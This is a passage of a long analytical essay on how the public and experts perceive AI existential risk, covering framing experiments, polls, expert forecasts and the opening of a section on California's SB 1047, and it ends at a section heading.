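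*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. Study 1 surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 surveyed 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 surveyed 4,800 Americans in June. Each study had four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening text about one topic (existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI), and the fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same for every topic.

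Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened. The table shows how reading the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, about three of the 69 hypotheses they had registered would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

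| What people rated | Scale | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* (Study 1) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines raised concern about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Study 3 asked the same question on a ten-point scale and found a rise of 0.31 points, which was not significant after correction. Only one result suggests that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, a fall of 0.42 in Study 2 that narrowly missed significance after correction. Study 3 did not reproduce it. The margin of error in Study 3 was about 0.3 points either way, so the headlines may have lowered the rated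 impact of present harms by up to 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but probably not by more.

The evidence that the headlines raised concern about catastrophe comes from the capability question, which asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm. Someone could come to think AI is able to cause a catastrophe without expecting it to. After Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi noticed that the question mixed likelihood with impact and added separate questions for each.

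In Study 3, people in every group rated immediate harms well above existential ones for both capability and likelihood. University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that people are "much more worried" about present risks. Part of this difference is reasonable, since biased software already exists and should be rated likelier than extinction. More surprisingly, people thought existential harms would have about the same impact as immediate ones if they occurred. Psychophysical numbing would produce this, but so would a ten-point scale, because someone who has given misinformation a 9 can rate human extinction only one point higher.

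### Attention in institutions

An experiment in which people read five headlines on one day can't show how years of coverage affect them, let alone how it affects governments. Freire and colleagues accept that the experiments count against the idea that talk of existential risk simply distracts individuals from immediate problems, but say the results leave open who sets the agenda, where funding and expertise go, and what regulators attend to. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords considered fears for human existence exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

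Institutions may be easier to distract than individuals. A person can start worrying about one danger without worrying less about another, but a committee that spends an hour on extinction has an hour less for biased hiring software. However, an alarming danger can bring in new money and staff, and some of those staff will also work on present harms.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into steps that must each be established. Critics say, for example, that such talk creates hype and investment. The paper argues that the release of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply, and that more investment would not necessarily cause distraction. It accepts that some distraction could occur if the talk is very abstract, concerns only systems that do not exist yet and explicitly plays down current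 harms. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare budgets, staff and hearing time before and after extinction became a prominent topic, and estimate what would have happened otherwise.

### One victim or many

In late 1987 an eighteen-month-old American girl, Jessica McClure, was trapped in a well for 58 hours, and people sent her family more than $700,000. In *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) note that similar resources spent on preventive health care could have saved hundreds of children, but that it is hard to raise money for children nobody can name. People respond more strongly to harm to one particular person than to a statistic about many, which is called the identifiable victim effect.

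Jenni and Loewenstein considered four explanations for why people care more about saving a known victim than statistical ones. A known victim makes a more vivid story. Her death is certain if nobody acts, while statistical deaths are only probable. She has already suffered the accident, so people think more about blame and rescue than about cost. She is also the whole group in danger, so saving her saves 100% of it. This last explanation mattered most in their two studies.

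That explanation doesn't clearly predict how people will react to the risk of extinction. Extinction would kill everyone at risk, so the threat should move people as much as a child trapped in a well does. But people may instead think of it as a small chance of death spread over billions, in which case a safety measure would seem to save only a tiny proportion of those at risk.

Recent replications cast doubt on the identified victim effect. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) reported that people donated more to identifiable victims, and attributed this to spontaneous sympathy. Maier and colleagues repeated the study in 2024 and found no such effect, according to the *Sympathy and callousness* entry in FORRT's database of replications. The kind of victim explained 0.0% of the variation in their results, with an upper limit of 0.3%. In *Revisiting the impact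 of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment by Kogut and Ritov with 2,003 Americans. Participants were no more willing to contribute for one identified victim than for one unidentified victim, according to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*.

An experiment on AI did find a difference, though in concern and not in donations. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis, working with Noetel and colleagues. The team wrote short stories about AI risks, including biased facial recognition, faked videos, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and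 rated their concern before and after. Concern rose whichever story they read, but more after the stories about a single victim.

The difference was small. Its p-value of 0.016 implies a gap of roughly a tenth of a standard deviation if about 900 people read each kind of story. If two people began equally concerned, the one who read about a single victim would have about a 53% chance of ending up more concerned than the one who read the statistics. This effect is close to the largest that Maier's replication could not rule out, so the two results are compatible. Both suggest that focusing on a single victim has much less effect than fundraisers and campaigners tend to assume.

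Ward and colleagues think the single victim raised concern by making the story more vivid. Participants rated the one-victim stories as more vivid, and once the researchers accounted for vividness, the remaining difference in concern was small enough to be chance (p = 0.42). A chart caption in the post calls the one-victim stories less vivid, but this contradicts both the text and the coefficients and is almost certainly a mistake. A more serious problem with the explanation is that the researchers assigned the stories at random but could not assign vividness, so people who were already alarmed by a story may have called it vivid for that reason.

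The most compelling story had a single victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was the only one set in a hypothetical future, whereas the others came from news reports. A story can therefore give a victim to a danger that nobody has experienced. In a reply to *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* on the discussion site LessWrong, a reader doubted that this would work for extinction, because an extinction scenario has to be specific to be vivid and specific scenarios seem to backfire.

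Ward's team say they take no position on whether raising concern is good, and suggest that the television series *Chernobyl* may have made people too afraid of nuclear power. Their result is not evidence that readers of the one-victim stories judged AI more accurately. If a harm affects one person in a million and a story describes only that person, the story may push readers' estimates of the risk further from the truth.

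### Jobs, children and extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 which messages about the dangers of AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each picked the most and least persuasive of four randomly chosen messages.

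Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, which varied least from one to another. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest score overall. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

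Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, which do campaign or policy work, and their paper openly aims to mobilise the public. That is a reason to treat the paper, especially its advice on strategy, with care. But they say warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they would hardly have wanted the poor result for existential risk.

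Forced choices only show which messages people prefer to others, so one theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. Each theme had only three messages, and one could change its score a lot. A line about a therapist chatbot pulled down the score for mental health. Without it, the theme's average was about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. A different line about extinction might have done better. Respondents were also predicting what would make them act, which people are often bad at.

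Focus groups gave a reason to doubt the predictions about jobs. Participants cared deeply about work but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many saw retraining as their own responsibility. A message can rank first in the comparison because it worries people most, yet lead few of them to write to Congress.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest several reasons why extinction messages are weak. One is that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, so they dismiss messages that remind them of it. They take this from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and existing views. If this were the main reason, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have scored about as badly, but they scored higher. The extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also raised people's ratings of what AI could do, whereas a defensive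 reaction should have lowered those ratings or left them unchanged. People may still avoid the subject in ways that neither study would detect, such as by never clicking on the headline.

Another explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth, so a fast-moving scenario such as *AI 2027* seems unrealistic to them. If an AI ability doubles every four months, it will be 8 times as great after one year and 512 times as great after three. Someone who expects each year to add as much as the first will guess 22 times. Experiments since 1975 have found such errors, even among educated people. But the threat to most office jobs also depends on rapid growth, and messages about jobs did best. The researchers did not ask respondents to estimate growth, so their data can't show whether those who were worst at estimating it liked the extinction messages least.

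Their remaining explanation, that people respond more to dangers they can relate to their own lives, fits the ranking better. It doesn't explain *The Day After* as easily, which Trippenbach and colleagues count as a success although nobody had lived through a full nuclear war. They reply that viewers in 1983 knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities. That is reasonable, but it means a danger can feel personal even if nobody has fully experienced it, and AI could acquire similar reference points. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred all these mechanisms from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence of them for AI.

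They also cite Google searches as evidence that extinction warnings have failed to mobilise people. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to 2025, even around well-known statements and summits, while searches for "AI suicide" jumped when newspapers reported the deaths of individual teenagers. Searches for "AI regulation" rose only with the suicide stories of August 2025. This evidence is suggestive, but people who worry about extinction may search for other words, and searches don't measure whether people campaign. The response to a researcher's resignation letter in September 2026 has since been a harder test of the claim.

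Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, close to the 57% in their own five-country survey who were concerned about jobs. Low concern therefore does not seem to be the problem, since people can evidently be concerned about both and still say that only one would lead them to contact a politician.

The paper recommends campaigning on jobs and children and using the resulting pressure to win rules that would also help against catastrophes, such as independent audits and safety tests before release. If this worked, attention to present harms would help prevent future ones, which would be the distraction hypothesis in reverse. The researchers admit that the campaign might win only age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about a system that escapes control.

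### A talk at Harvard

Experiments with headlines may reveal little about how people respond to a full argument, because a headline takes seconds to read. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. He then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, who raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

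*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience taken before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe outcome, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the paper reports as a rise from 50% to 70%.

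The median makes the change look bigger than it was. It is the middle person's answer, and because the answer ranges are wide, a few people moving from one range to the next can shift it by 20 points. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
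|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Random changes of mind would have gone up and down about equally often, so something that evening raised people's estimates. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the arguments. Some people may have felt that a higher number was expected of them after an hour with a speaker who believes in the danger, although the survey was anonymous. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk on a book with an alarming title, and half of those who came did not complete both surveys. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study.

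An earlier study has a similar weakness. *Paper Summary*, a post about research on 500 American and Dutch participants, reports that articles and videos about AI raised awareness of extinction risk in 26% to 64% of people, depending on the item. The researchers counted everyone whose answer went up. Some answers would go up by chance if people answered twice without seeing anything in between, so part of each percentage is probably noise.

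At Harvard, newcomers and experts gave similar estimates before the talk, but newcomers gave higher ones afterwards. Newcomers also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the audience as a whole. Kestin and Soares suggest that people were updating their beliefs and felt they understood the matter better. They may be right, since people more familiar with the subject had probably heard the arguments already and had less to learn from them. But those people had probably also heard more of the replies, and someone hearing a good argument for the first time is poorly placed to know what is wrong with it.

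Nobody knows the true probability, so nobody can check whether the talk made people's estimates more accurate by raising them. Researchers could still test how much the estimates depend on the speaker by having half of an audience hear an equally able speaker argue the other side. If each speaker moved newcomers by 12 points in his own direction, their answers would depend mainly on whom they happened to hear.

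The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. Respondents could agree without committing to anything, and the surveys did not measure whether they did anything afterwards.

### Making a distant risk feel close

Psychological distance, or how remote a danger feels, may explain why agreement seldom leads to action. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) describes a program that tries to reduce this distance by having people write stories about their own lives in a possible future. They first answer questions about their circumstances, which the program uses to plan a plot and write an opening. They then continue the story, and whenever they pause, the program suggests a few words they can accept or ignore.

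The researchers tested it on two policy risks unrelated to AI. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. In the other, with 894 people, the story was about a cyberattack on satellites. One group spent six or seven minutes writing about the risk with the program, a second read an expert-written story on the same issue, and a third used the program to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how far the first group's scores exceeded those of the other two, in standard deviations.

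| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the issue felt | Reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the issue felt | Irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | Reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | Irrelevant writing | 0.10 (may be chance) | 0.67 |

The program made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but it changed opinions on policy much more for satellites than for science funding. Making a risk feel closer therefore does not automatically increase support for policies to address it. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. Ideology also explained more of the variation in people's views of it. The researchers also changed the policy questions between the experiments, which makes the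 comparison less exact, but they found little sign that differences between the studies explained the gap.

AI has had so much coverage that opinions about it may by now be as hard to change as those on science funding. Opinions about losing control of AI might be easier to change, since many people have thought less about that risk than about jobs. But the satellite stories seem to have worked partly by showing people how much they already relied on satellites, for instance to pay by card. A story about losing one's job to AI could likewise use familiar details, while a story about a system that nobody has built would have to invent most of them.

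Invented details can also put people off. In the satellite experiment, 37% of the substantive criticisms concerned plausibility, and one participant found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". The program still shifted opinion more in this experiment than in the other one. Other participants became so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped considering the policy.

The satellite experiment also measured what people intended to do, such as whether they would vote against a candidate or ballot measure that cut funding for satellite security. Writing with the program raised these intentions by 0.41 standard deviations compared with reading a story. The researchers measured intentions straight after the writing, so they do not know how long the effect lasted or whether anyone's vote would change.

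Feeling close to a satellite attack does not make people better at judging how likely one is. Whoever runs the program chooses the scenario, and Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that the program could make a manufactured risk feel as personal as a real one. Either side of the argument over AI could use it. A campaigner might have people write about the day an AI system escaped control, and a company might have them write about a parent who died waiting for a drug that AI would have discovered.

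## Asking people how likely AI is to destroy humanity

Within about five weeks in September and October 2026, four polling teams asked Americans whether AI might end humanity. The share who seemed to think so ranged from 33% to 73%, but the teams asked different questions and counted different answers.

| Poll | What people judged | Answers counted | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | The risk that AI will destroy humanity | Almost certain, significant or moderate | 2,064 adults, online | 63% |
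| Quinnipiac | Their concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | Adults nationwide | 73% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Whether AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk | That it could | Voters | 62% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | High or very high | 2,545 adults from a randomly recruited panel | 33% |

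Sampling error explains little of this range. The ABC team gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points, or 2.8 for questions it asked only half the sample.

Politico's 63% is higher than ABC's 33% mostly because it includes people who saw a moderate risk. According to The Blaze, 17% of Politico's respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Without the moderate group, the total is 37%, close to ABC's figure. ABC's figure combines "high" and "very high" answers, according to a Taiwanese report on the poll, 聯合新聞網's *美67％民眾不認同川普放任AI發展*.

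Someone who sees only one chance in a thousand can truthfully say that AI "could" destroy humanity. Common Dreams quotes Politico's summary of its poll, that 63% of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day". That figure overstates how many expect it to happen. It probably also understates how many think it is possible, because people who chose a very low risk may think so too.

The Quinnipiac University poll asked about concern and found that 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Concern depends on the size of a harm as well as its probability. A passenger would be very concerned about a 1% chance that the plane will crash. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction could, without contradicting herself, tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, Politico that the risk is moderate, Reuters that AI could get out of control, and ABC that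 the risk isn't high.

Small changes in wording can have large effects. YouGov found that 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race, far fewer than were worried about AI in the other poll. Yet AI is a technology, so anyone worried about AI ending the human race should also be worried about a technology doing so. Some of the gap may be due to the verbs, because "could potentially threaten" is easier to agree with than "will cause", or to a change in opinion between the surveys. But mentioning AI probably also brings to mind a specific danger that "a technology" does not.

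The four questions also don't specify how the disaster would happen. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same ranking from a mid-September poll. Someone who fears a terrorist with an AI-designed virus and someone who fears a system nobody can switch off might therefore give Politico the same answer but want different laws.

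### Whether people have a number in mind

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, held a tournament on existential risks in 2022. In a follow-up, it asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction. The median estimate was a few per cent when people gave a percentage, but a tiny fraction of one per cent when they filled in the X in "1 in X" with the odds of other events for reference.

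A difference this large matters for policy because the expected loss is proportional to the probability. A government that used the public's estimate in a cost-benefit analysis could reach opposite conclusions depending on how its pollster laid out the form.

Neither format measures what people really think. The percentage format probably pushes answers up because people tend to write whole numbers. A person who means "very unlikely" writes 1 or 5, and few think of writing 0.0001. The other format makes tiny chances easy to express, but it may push answers down because the reference odds suggest what sort of number is normal. This would be anchoring, the pull of a number seen just before answering, which also affected the students who had five seconds to multiply the numbers 1 through 8.

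Most people seem to have a vague belief about the risk, such as "unlikely, but it could happen", and turn it into a number when somebody asks. The format of the question can therefore affect the number they give. The format would hardly matter if they already had a number in mind. Someone who knows that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius, for example, can work out the answer in Fahrenheit.

People can have real beliefs about AI risks even when those beliefs are vague. In the ABC poll, according to The Pulse of NH, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk of it causing extinction. This order is sensible, since AI systems have already broken into computers but have not caused an extinction. People can rank dangers like this without having a probability for any of them.

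Some people may form an opinion only because a pollster asks for one. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In it, 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, 11% said a positive one, and the other half were unsure or did not answer. In the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, which leaves almost nobody undecided. The questions differ a little, but many people who pick a side when asked to would probably choose "not sure" if the poll offered it.

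People also agree with statements that seem to conflict. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) reports a Yahoo/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults from October 2025. In it, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. These shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of the sample must have called both likely. Both answers can be consistent, because AI might escape control without surpassing human intelligence. "Somewhat likely" can also mean a 40% chance, and two incompatible outcomes can each have a 40% chance. But some respondents were probably just agreeing with whatever sounded plausible.

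In the same survey, 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. Seven months later, only 27% of 3,008 registered voters said human extinction from AI was likely, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). The figures may differ because many people take "destroy humanity" to include a ruined civilisation with survivors. The pollsters also sampled different groups and may have offered different answer options.

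Only 6% of voters in Jain's poll put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters called extinction likely but left AI off the list, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who called it likely. They may not have quite meant it, since people who truly expected everyone to die would surely care more. Or they may expect it to happen long after they are dead, or doubt that any politician could prevent it. A list of two also leaves little room for anything besides the cost of living and one other worry. Each explanation could be true of different people, and the poll can't show how many people each one fits.

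Asking people to compare causes avoids some of these problems. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 citizens could choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. But a ranking doesn't show how likely people think extinction is. Someone who thinks it is practically impossible can still choose nuclear war as the most likely cause.

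### Insensitivity to scale and to probability

Insensitivity to scale means that people's concern or willingness to pay barely grows as a harm gets larger, and psychophysical numbing is one form of it. Probability neglect means that their concern or willingness to pay barely changes as the harm becomes more or less likely, as in the experiment with electric shocks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* applied this research to global disasters. Yudkowsky is an AI theorist who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. One of his examples is a study in which researchers asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Separate groups were told that the number of birds was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People offered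 only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds.

The usual explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird covered in oil and pay according to how that image makes them feel. They may also have a fixed amount in mind for a good cause, whatever its size. Each group saw only one number, so people had nothing to compare it with. People who saw all three would probably have paid more for the largest, if only to look consistent.

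Yudkowsky thought human extinction raised a worse problem than insensitivity. He argued that the subject makes people think differently, more as they do about stories, so someone who would never hurt a child may say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. This is an observation, not an experimental result, and people who say such things may be joking. If he is right, it would help explain how voters can call extinction likely and then rank other issues above it.

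His essay also describes biases that make disasters seem too likely, such as the tendency to find detailed stories persuasive. He warns readers against looking for biases only in arguments they dislike, since someone who knows many biases can find a reason to dismiss almost any argument.

Both kinds of insensitivity could affect answers to Quinnipiac's question about concern. If concern hardly depends on probability, 73% might have been concerned whether they thought the chance was 1% or 50%. Researchers could test this by telling random groups that experts put the chance at 0.1%, 1% or 10% and comparing their concern. The ABC results suggest that people pay some attention to probability, because half as many saw a high risk of extinction as saw a high risk of job losses, which most would consider the lesser harm.

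### Extinction compared with near-extinction

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction would prevent all future human history. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested whether ordinary people agree. They asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population and one that kills everyone. People ranked extinction as the worst outcome, but most saw a greater difference between no catastrophe and the 80% catastrophe than between the 80% catastrophe and extinction.

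The majority was right if only people alive today count, because the first step kills 6.4 billion of the 8 billion and the second kills the remaining 1.6 billion. The answer looks like a mistake only to someone who gives great moral weight to the loss of all future generations, and careful people disagree about how much weight that loss deserves.

Other versions of the question suggest that most people hadn't thought about the future. When the researchers told participants to consider the long-term consequences, more of them judged extinction to be uniquely bad, and still more did so after reading that survivors would build a very long and good future. The share also rose when the question was about zebras, or when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the many individual deaths, and see more clearly what else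 is lost through extinction when they don't have to imagine people dying.

If people seem to judge the size of the loss differently when someone mentions the future, polls about AI may measure less than they appear to. A respondent who sees a "high risk of human extinction" may picture billions of deaths and give little thought to whether anyone would be left to rebuild. This hardly matters for most policies, since few would prevent extinction but not near-extinction. It matters more for choices such as how much to spend on shelters and food stores that would help a small group survive.

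### What specialists estimate

Experts try to define the harm, estimate its probability and give reasons that others can challenge, which most poll respondents have no time to do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions about world events) made forecasts and then debated them in teams. The AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the superforecasters put it at about 0.4%. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap.

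In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts anonymously gave ratings and reasons, saw what the others had written, and could then revise their answers. Anonymity stops people from deferring to a famous name, and sharing reasons removes disagreements caused by misread definitions. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, in the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that nobody took new measures against the risk, and once assuming that governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce it.

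| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

With no new measures, the average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so these Delphi estimates are not comparable with polls about human extinction. Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005. Saeri and colleagues admit that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that some experts may have thought mainly about money because it is easiest to count. In earlier tournaments, a catastrophe meant around 800 million deaths, and estimates of the chance of one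 by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined estimate of the 18 risks and warn readers not to infer one. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But the risks overlap heavily, since a single AI-designed virus could count under both of the first two rows of the table, so the true figure could be far lower.

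The averages also hide disagreement. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average, and individual experts could be much further apart. When experts named the three risks that concerned them most, only 26.8% included the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks. Picking at random would have given each risk 12.5%. Experts' answers also changed with the question. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity. Experts had rated severity only for risks in their own field, but they chose their top concerns from the full list. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's expertise may stand out for other reasons, which sounds much like availability.

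Individual researchers disagree even more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99% chance of existential catastrophe and Yann LeCun's view that the chance is effectively zero. The Straits Times reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%.

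### Familiarity with the arguments

Field surveyed 111 people who work on AI or had studied it at graduate level, and found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off. The other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. Those least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with the ideas used in research on AI safety. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. This is the argument that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. (The abstract, which says that only 21% had heard of the idea, doesn't match the paper's own table.)

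Field suggests that unfamiliarity helps to explain the lack of concern. It is just as plausible that lack of concern explains the unfamiliarity, since researchers who find the danger far-fetched have little reason to read about it. Only ten respondents, about 9% of the sample, were safety researchers, and most of them came from an AI safety fellowship that Field also belonged to. Because they were the most concerned and the most familiar with the terms, they alone could account for much of the correlation. The most concerned people also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that they are the ones who need to study more. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied.

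The experts' answers, like the public's, depended on the wording. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. But a reporter who saw only the first figure would describe the profession very differently from one who saw only the second.

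### Whether expert numbers should be the standard

Governments have to decide how much to spend on safety. An expert who gives a 3% chance at least specifies what would happen, by when and how likely it is, none of which is clear from "moderate risk". Experts can also split the problem into parts and test some of them. Some have a record of good forecasts on shorter-term questions, which is evidence that they can handle probabilities, and there is no such evidence for members of the public whose estimates fall sharply when the question format changes.

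But nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and that skill may not help with a question about 2100. Specialists know more about AI, but people who expect a disaster are more likely to make a career of studying the risk, and people who work for AI companies have money at stake in the answer. Averaging their estimates doesn't remove a bias that most of them share. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

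Expert estimates are probably still the best available, mainly because they come with reasons, but they are a poor standard for judging whether the public's answers are right. If the true chance of extinction were 3%, a person who called the risk high would not be mistaken, since most people would call a 3% chance of a plane crash very high.

Some decisions don't depend on which group of experts is right. A 0.4% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 32 million expected deaths, and a 3% chance to 240 million, so a cheap safety test that removed even a small part of the risk would be worthwhile on either estimate. A pause of several years would have far greater downsides, including delayed medicines, so whether it was worthwhile could depend on which estimate is right.

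## California's AI laws: harms with known victims and harms not yet seen

In 2024 California's lawmakers considered whether to regulate AI to prevent catastrophes that nobody had experienced and whose probability experts disputed. They took up the question again in 2025, along with a bill on chatbots, which two families blamed for the deaths of their teenage sons. The same governor, Gavin Newsom, signed or vetoed each bill, so comparing them is one way to test whether lawmakers act more readily when a harm has known victims.

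### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the June version covered AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model at the time, so the bill would not have covered any existing model at first.

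SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or a serious crime committed by an AI model on its own, if either caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Other harms of similar gravity also counted.

The bill would have required developers to protect a model from theft before training it, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that named the tests they would use. Before releasing the model, they would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and add safeguards. The bill would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and hire outside auditors. The audit requirement would have started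 in 2028 under the June version and in 2026 under a later version summarised by CalMatters.

Under the June version of the bill, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. If that cost was $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million and then $30 million. The state Senate had already passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, although no one had suffered the harms it described.

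### The dispute over evidence

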